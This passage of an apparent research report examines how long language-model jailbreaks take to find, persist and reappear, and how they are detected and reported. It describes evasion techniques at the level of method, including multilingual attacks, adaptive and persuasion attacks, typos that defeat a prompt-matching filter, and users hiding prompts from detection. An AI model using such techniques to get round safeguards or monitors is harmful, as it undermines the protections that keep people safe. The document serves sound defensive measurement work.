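| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, and chance alone would produce about one such interval. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu. The results show no general rule that less widely used languages are riskier, although earlier work on chatbots had suggested one. The Telugu conversations showed that Qwen3-Next often tried to help but failed because it used its tools badly, so its low ratio in that language does not mean that it refused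 more reliably.

An attacker who can switch languages does better than any of these ratios implies. GPT-5.1 failed on 77% of prompts in at least one of the seven languages. Part of the rise from 44% comes from having seven times as many conversations. But if the languages had been independent attempts, each succeeding about half the time, the total would have been about 99%, so some tasks evidently stayed hard in every language.

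This study measures time by the number of strategies tried, so it ignores how long each one takes, which might be three turns or ten. The attacker's messages in Telugu also used about five times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) as the same messages in English, so an attacker paying by the token would find Telugu even less attractive than its hazard ratio suggests. The strategist wrote its plans in batches of ten without learning which had failed, whereas a human attacker would learn from earlier failures. The hazard per strategy is useful for comparing models against one fixed attacker, but it can't be converted into days before a real attacker succeeds.

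The Cox model also assumes that a language has the same effect on the first strategy as on the tenth. The equivalent assumption failed in *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), which recorded when nine language models first abandoned a correct answer under up to eight rounds of pressure. The effects of sudden changes of topic varied over the conversation. Statistical models in which such factors stretch or shorten the time to failure had about half the prediction error of the Cox models. Giving up a correct answer is not a jailbreak, but the assumption could easily fail for jailbreaks too.

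### From testers to attackers

Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could use the time testers take to get past safeguards to estimate the risk from real attackers. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model would need 30 days to reach a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and getting the same requests past the safeguards takes another 20 days. The novice then reaches a 10% chance on day 50. If most novices give up by day 40, the safeguards have prevented much of the harm. But the 20 days come from a test, and conditions change after release.

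The hazard rises as attackers learn, but it also falls because they tend to try their most promising ideas first. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two effects might roughly cancel. A developer can model both by letting the hazard depend on the hours already spent, but would need many more than four successes to estimate how the hazard changes with effort.

Sharing distorts the estimate more. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can find it in minutes, and an average based on separate searches no longer applies. The time to the first discovery is less affected, though attackers can shorten that too by telling each other what has failed. Clymer and colleagues treat sharing as a scenario instead of trying to predict it. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level because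 misuse still takes a lot of time. A developer that responds within a month would be in time. The three-month figure depends on example inputs, and if an attack took only an afternoon, the risk would exceed the acceptable level almost immediately.

A more valuable model attracts more attackers, which makes an estimate in calendar days unreliable. An estimate in hours of attack can still hold, because the developer can keep the same hazard per hour and update its forecast of how many hours people will spend. With the 189-hour estimate, the first jailbreak would take about 19 days on average at ten hours of attacks a day, and less than a day at 200 hours a day.

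That calculation treats a thousand people who each spend an hour the same as ten people who each spend a hundred hours, and predicts about five successes from either group. Littlewood and colleagues questioned whether many small attacks equal a few large ones. Nobody in the ten searches succeeded in under ten hours, so a thousand casual users might find nothing. A valuable model also attracts more skilled attackers, who raise the hazard per hour. Counting hours doesn't correct for this, so the developer has to test again with better testers.

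If safeguards change on a schedule, each unfinished search of the old version can be treated as censored at the update, and a new search begins. If the developer instead patches whatever testers are about to break, it cuts off the searches closest to success, and the old version looks stronger than it was. Attackers also bring their experience to the new version, so restarting the count at zero hours may understate their effort. When patches are frequent, Clymer and colleagues suggest updating the test system after every three successful requests as well as every 24 hours, based on an expert judgement that a novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day.

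Testers differ from attackers in skill, but if they are better than the novices a developer worries about, their times are a lower bound for novices. The bound does not apply to the few attackers who are better than the testers, and a public release gives many more people the chance to try. Testing with a weaker attacker can also make a safeguard look better than it is. Talokar and colleagues first weakened their attacking and judging models other than the strategist, which had little effect. When they then replaced the strategist with a less capable model too, the average score for harmful tasks completed fell from about 70% to 59%.

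Account bans are another difference that a developer can allow for. Clymer and colleagues would let testers keep their accounts but add time to their totals whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team would measure how long it takes to get a new account.

Differences in motive are harder to correct for. A tester paid for a high score may exploit the scoring, as happened in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A real attacker needs instructions that work and may keep going long after a tester would have collected the money. The developer can't tell from such a test whether real attackers would be faster or slower. To find out, it would have to compare its testers' times with those of attackers it caught breaking the same safeguard, and its monitoring may miss the most skilled attackers.

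## Measuring how long a known jailbreak keeps working

After someone finds a jailbreak, the developer or anyone else who has the prompts can check whether it still works by retrying them over time and on new versions of the model. Four intervals are worth measuring, and each needs different records.

| Quantity | Starts when | Ends when | Data needed | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The jailbreak first works for someone | Its success rate falls below a threshold | Repeated tests of the same prompts on each version | Anyone with the prompts and access to the model |
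| Time from report to mitigation | The developer receives a report | A retest puts the rate below the threshold | Date of receipt, date of the change, retest | The developer; the reporter can do the retest |
| Reappearance | The mitigation takes effect | The rate rises above the threshold again | The same tests on later versions | Anyone with the prompts and access |
| Time from first use to detection | Someone first uses the jailbreak successfully | The developer notices | Records of past traffic | The developer |

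The threshold has the same role as the stated level in a graded definition of a fix, and the tester has to choose it in advance.

Suppose someone first uses a jailbreak on 1 March. The developer's monitoring detects it on 11 March, a researcher reports it on 15 March, and a new classifier blocks it on 22 March. On 1 June the jailbreak works again on a new version of the model, and the developer fixes it on 10 June. Detection took 10 days, and mitigation took 7 days from the report. The jailbreak persisted for 21 days and reappeared 71 days after the first fix. Attackers could use it for 30 days in total, but a developer that published only its time to mitigation would report just 7 of them.

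Persistence is worth measuring only on a service that the developer keeps changing, because a jailbreak of a downloaded open model never stops working.

### What happened to the prompts of 2023

Much of the public evidence on persistence dates from ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped similarly worded prompts into families and took five prompts from each of the 11 largest. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited and ran the same set on three date-stamped versions of GPT-3.5.

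| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success with no jailbreak | Average of the 55 prompts | Best of the 55 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

At a threshold of 50%, the average prompt still worked in June but had stopped working by November. ChatGPT may have changed between the June and November versions, so the test only narrows down when the prompts stopped working to a 146-day window.

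In November, asking a question with one of the jailbreaks was less likely to succeed than asking it plainly. The new version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the sum came inside one of the blocked prompts, and Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised them. Putting random typos into 10% of the words was enough to evade it, and raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. A retest of the exact texts would therefore have recorded most of these jailbreaks as no longer working, even though several would still have worked with a few typos.

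Shen and colleagues also report that five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the earliest had stayed online for over 240 days. That figure measures how long people kept sharing the prompt, not how long it worked. All five were among the 55, so none succeeded more than 47.7% of the time on the November version.

The time a prompt circulates online can also understate how long it works. Small families of prompts circulated for only 42 days on average, but some of their members kept working longer than the famous prompts. Of 129 prompts sampled from outside the 11 largest families, three still worked more than 80% of the time in November.

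A much larger study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), analysed 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets, but it can't be used to follow individual jailbreaks. It counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the assistant scored high for toxic language. This rule counts an exchange of insults as a jailbreak and may miss a polite explanation of how to make a weapon.

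Only one of the datasets, WildChat, covered a long enough period to show trends. In it, users' messages stayed about as toxic over time, while the assistant's replies became somewhat less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Yet the June version of GPT-3.5 was almost as vulnerable to known jailbreak prompts as the March version. Both can be true because an update can make a model's ordinary conversation less toxic without stopping prompts that people wrote to defeat it.

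The two studies also seem to disagree about whether attackers were escalating. Creo and colleagues found that users' messages did not become more complex over time and concluded that human jailbreakers had reached a practical limit. Shen and colleagues found that shared jailbreak prompts kept getting longer, with peaks in the months when OpenAI released updates, though longer prompts were not significantly more successful. Shen and colleagues' result is more relevant to persistence because it concerns texts that people presented as jailbreaks.

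### How detectors age, and how late they notice

A developer's detector can become outdated too. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a dated set of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts covering February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from a heavily cleaned version of Shen and colleagues' collection. The researchers simulated the other 3,000 using 76 suitable prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. For each day, they drew ten of these prompts at random, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing totals, and added a harmful request to each.

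The mix of prompts changed gradually as newly popular prompts replaced older ones. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own classifications prevented nearly all of this increase. With the threshold set to flag one harmless prompt in 1,000, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period. The retrained detector missed 0.3%, the same as when people labelled every new prompt by hand.

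These figures show how well a detector performs as it ages, not how long jailbreaks keep working, because nobody tested the prompts on successive versions of a model. The rise to 5.5% is also based on little data. The set has roughly 360 jailbreaks in any four weeks, so 5.5% is about 20 misses, and one newly popular prompt could account for all of them. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

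Gradual retraining works only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones. To catch those that don't, Piet and colleagues propose a second monitor that examines a prompt's effects instead of its wording. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful request with ten different ones and checks how many kinds of harmful answer come back. The researchers tested both detectors on two types of automated attack that were absent from their data. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%.

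How soon a developer notices a jailbreak also depends on how often people use it. If they use it *u* times a day and the developer has an independent chance *q* of noticing each use, the average wait until it notices is about

1/(*uq*) days

If *q*, the chance that any one use is noticed, is 2%, a jailbreak used 50 times a day goes unnoticed for about a day, and one used every other day goes unnoticed for about 100 days. Real delays are probably longer, because a detector that misses a prompt once will tend to miss it again.

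Some users keep their prompts private. In the 2023 collection, members of a Discord group asked each other not to post one family of jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection. These jailbreaks took 109 days to reach public websites and 142 to reach Reddit. A developer that relied on public forums would have learned of them months after their first use.

Developers could measure the delay between a jailbreak's first use and its discovery by searching their stored traffic for earlier uses, as far back as it goes. Outsiders can't do this, and Piet and colleagues say privacy restrictions ruled out testing on providers' traffic. Even the developer's figure would be too low, because it would include only jailbreaks that somebody had noticed. Suppose many jailbreaks come into use on the same day and the true delays average 200 days, with a constant chance of detection each day. After 90 days the developer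 will have noticed 36% of them, with an average delay of about 42 days. The developer should therefore recalculate the figure for each such group as late discoveries come in.

### Replaying old jailbreaks

Programmers use regression tests to check that an update hasn't brought back an old bug. A replay test does the same for jailbreaks. The tester keeps the same set of known jailbreaks, harmful requests, number of attempts, judge and threshold, reruns the jailbreaks on each new version, and records which ones have crossed the threshold in either direction. Repeating the test over several versions measures how long jailbreaks keep working and whether they return after they stop.

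Companies already sell such tests. 0DIN reports jailbreaks to the affected vendors, later publishes them, and then packages them as tests. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) calls these tests "n-day probes", after the security term for flaws that are already public. 0DIN's commercial scanner runs more than 450 probes on a schedule and tracks how the results change over time.

A replay test needs several attempts per prompt. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers to each of its jailbreak prompts, and for nearly one prompt in five the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. If a jailbreak has a constant 50% chance of success and a tester tries it once on each of four model versions, there is a 31% chance that it will seem to work, then stop, then work again.

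*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and tried the same 660 attack texts on four Llama and eight GPT models in order of release. Success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones, most clearly within a model family. But some small models also had low rates because they couldn't follow the more complicated jailbreaks and gave muddled answers. A low rate on an old model may therefore reflect limited ability, and a later, more capable version could become easier to jailbreak without any change in its safeguards.

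Huang and colleagues wrote the attack texts using two older models, Llama 2-7B and GPT-4o-mini. One of the 11 methods, PAIR, normally reads the target's refusals and rewrites its prompt until the target complies. Here the newer models received only prompts PAIR had written earlier. The results therefore show that old PAIR prompts are losing their effect, but not how well PAIR would do if it attacked the newer models directly.

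In Franco's tests against Claude Fable 5, fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play templates succeeded in 0.04% of nearly 47,000 attempts, compared with 5.0% for the strongest adaptive attack, which tries several prompts and develops the most promising. On Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.17% and 8.5%. The adaptive attack sends many queries per request, so its rates are not for single attempts. Still, a developer that replayed only the fixed disguises would have concluded that both models were almost impossible to jailbreak.

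A replay test can measure only how well a model resists attacks that the tester already knows, and the score becomes less informative once a developer trains on those attacks. A classifier can memorise 450 prompts without getting any better at blocking others. Adding typos and rewordings to each replay would expose the crudest memorisation, as it did for GPT-3.5, and keeping part of the set secret would also help. Neither method measures how well a model would resist an entirely new kind of attack. For that, the developer needs testers who search for new attacks and can adapt as they go.

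If a tester replaces the old attacks with new ones, the results are no longer comparable with earlier ones. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers by an average of 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in the previous edition for text models. The report warns against reading this as an improvement in safety, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges had all changed. A tester can keep results comparable by adding each year's new jailbreaks as a separate group and continuing to replay the earlier groups unchanged.

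### Jailbreaks that come back

A new version can also be more vulnerable to a known jailbreak than the one before it. Franco tested a persuasion attack in which another AI model rewrites the harmful request once, using techniques such as an appeal to authority or a hypothetical scenario. The attack succeeded on 3.0% of requests with Opus 4.8, 0.4% with Fable 5 and 7.6% with Fable 5.1. If the threshold for a working jailbreak is a 1% success rate, this one worked on Opus 4.8, stopped working on Fable 5 and worked again on Fable 5.1.

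This is evidence about a technique, not particular prompts, because the attacker wrote new prompts each time. Part of the 18-fold rise may come from Franco's newer attacker model and part from Fable 5.1 itself. Replaying the old Fable 5 prompts on Fable 5.1 would separate the two explanations. If those prompts also succeeded far more often than they had on Fable 5, the model would be responsible.

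Comparing only Opus 4.8 with Fable 5.1 would have shown a moderate increase and missed the dip between them. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in AI-written code, found the same problem. For three developers, the gap between how well the code worked and how secure it was widened in the intermediate models, but comparing only the first and newest models would show it shrinking. Replay tests should therefore cover every version, including minor updates.

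The threshold can also hide a known jailbreak that starts working again. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak on Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the successors to both models resisted all their attacks in July 2026. But because their threshold was about 75%, they would still have reported no universal jailbreaks if an attack's success rate had risen from 5% to 70% between versions. Publishing each attack's success rate would let readers apply a lower threshold.

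### Why times to fix are missing

Outsiders can calculate many intervals in a software flaw's lifecycle from public dates. According to figures from the security company VulnCheck, reported by The Decoder, the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120. For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that neither policymakers nor the public can see how quickly vendors respond.

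This is partly because few reports enter a system that would record a date. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Researchers who use other routes may hear nothing back. Shen and colleagues notified five organisations, including OpenAI, of their findings, but only LMSYS had acknowledged the message by the time they submitted their paper.

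Confidentiality terms keep many of the remaining dates private. Both companies' reward programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless the company consents to disclosure. A researcher may therefore know when they reported a jailbreak and when it stopped working, but be unable to publish either date. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. This programme could produce the first public series of response times if enough people use it and publish their dates.

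Developers also grade the severity of the reports they receive, often by private criteria, and their grading can change the statistics. Suppose a developer receives ten reports and fixes six of them, after 2, 4, 5, 9, 14 and 20 days, while the other four are still open after 90 days. The median time to fix, counting the open reports, is 17 days. If the developer classes the four open reports as too minor to count, the median falls to 7 days, although it has fixed nothing faster. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that companies have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Some may prefer to keep no record, since a record could later help someone sue them for negligence.

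Reporting forms omit information needed to calculate how long a jailbreak keeps working. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, whose forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Most record the model's name but have no standard field for its version or for whether the reporter used the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Without the version, nobody can tell later whether a jailbreak survived an update. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has made the flaw public or is about to, which is the equivalent of the disclosure date in the software lifecycle.

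### A clearinghouse, and what it could publish

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers open year-round reporting channels, publish their severity criteria and narrow their confidentiality agreements. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would receive reports, grade them by one standard, notify every affected developer at once and set a limited period of secrecy while the developers work on a fix. Afterwards, it would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

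With a clearinghouse, developers would no longer grade themselves, and each jailbreak would have the same start date for every developer it affects. The clearinghouse would have to keep retesting each jailbreak in case it starts working again, and it could not measure the time from first use to detection without the developers' logs.

The FLARE-AI tool, which Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, provides part of this. A researcher fills in one form of up to 30 fields, six of them required, and the tool turns it into a machine-readable report for any number of developers, agencies and databases. When it launched on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

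FLARE-AI deliberately keeps no central store of reports, so it can't produce statistics by itself, but CERT/CC, one of its recipients, could. Carnegie Mellon University, which hosts CERT/CC, says that reports can go from FLARE-AI into VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. If CERT/CC recorded when each jailbreak report arrived and when the jailbreak first failed in a retest, it could calculate the time to fix.

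There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A collection of working jailbreaks would attract attackers, which is one reason Longpre and colleagues chose not to store reports. Anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it, and sometimes even afterwards by adding a few typos. Creo and colleagues worry especially about researchers publishing attacks more sophisticated than ordinary users would invent, because many people could copy them before developers could defend against them.

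These are arguments for withholding prompts and harmful answers, and they apply much less to dates. Anthropic already separates dates from sensitive details in its public ledger of flaws it has found in other people's software. Before it tells the software's maintainers about a flaw, it publishes only a date and a cryptographic fingerprint of its record of the flaw. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but Anthropic can later use it to prove that the record existed, unaltered, on that date. After reporting the flaw to the maintainers, it adds the discovery date, the status and the severity. A developer could keep the same kind of ledger for jailbreaks of its own models.

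Dates can still help an attacker a little. An attacker who sees that an entry has been open for 60 days learns that a working jailbreak exists and that the developer is finding it hard to stop. A clearinghouse could reduce this risk by publishing individual dates only after a fix has passed a retest, and by reporting the total number and median age of open cases across all developers. Leaving the open cases out entirely would make the slowest developers look faster than they are.
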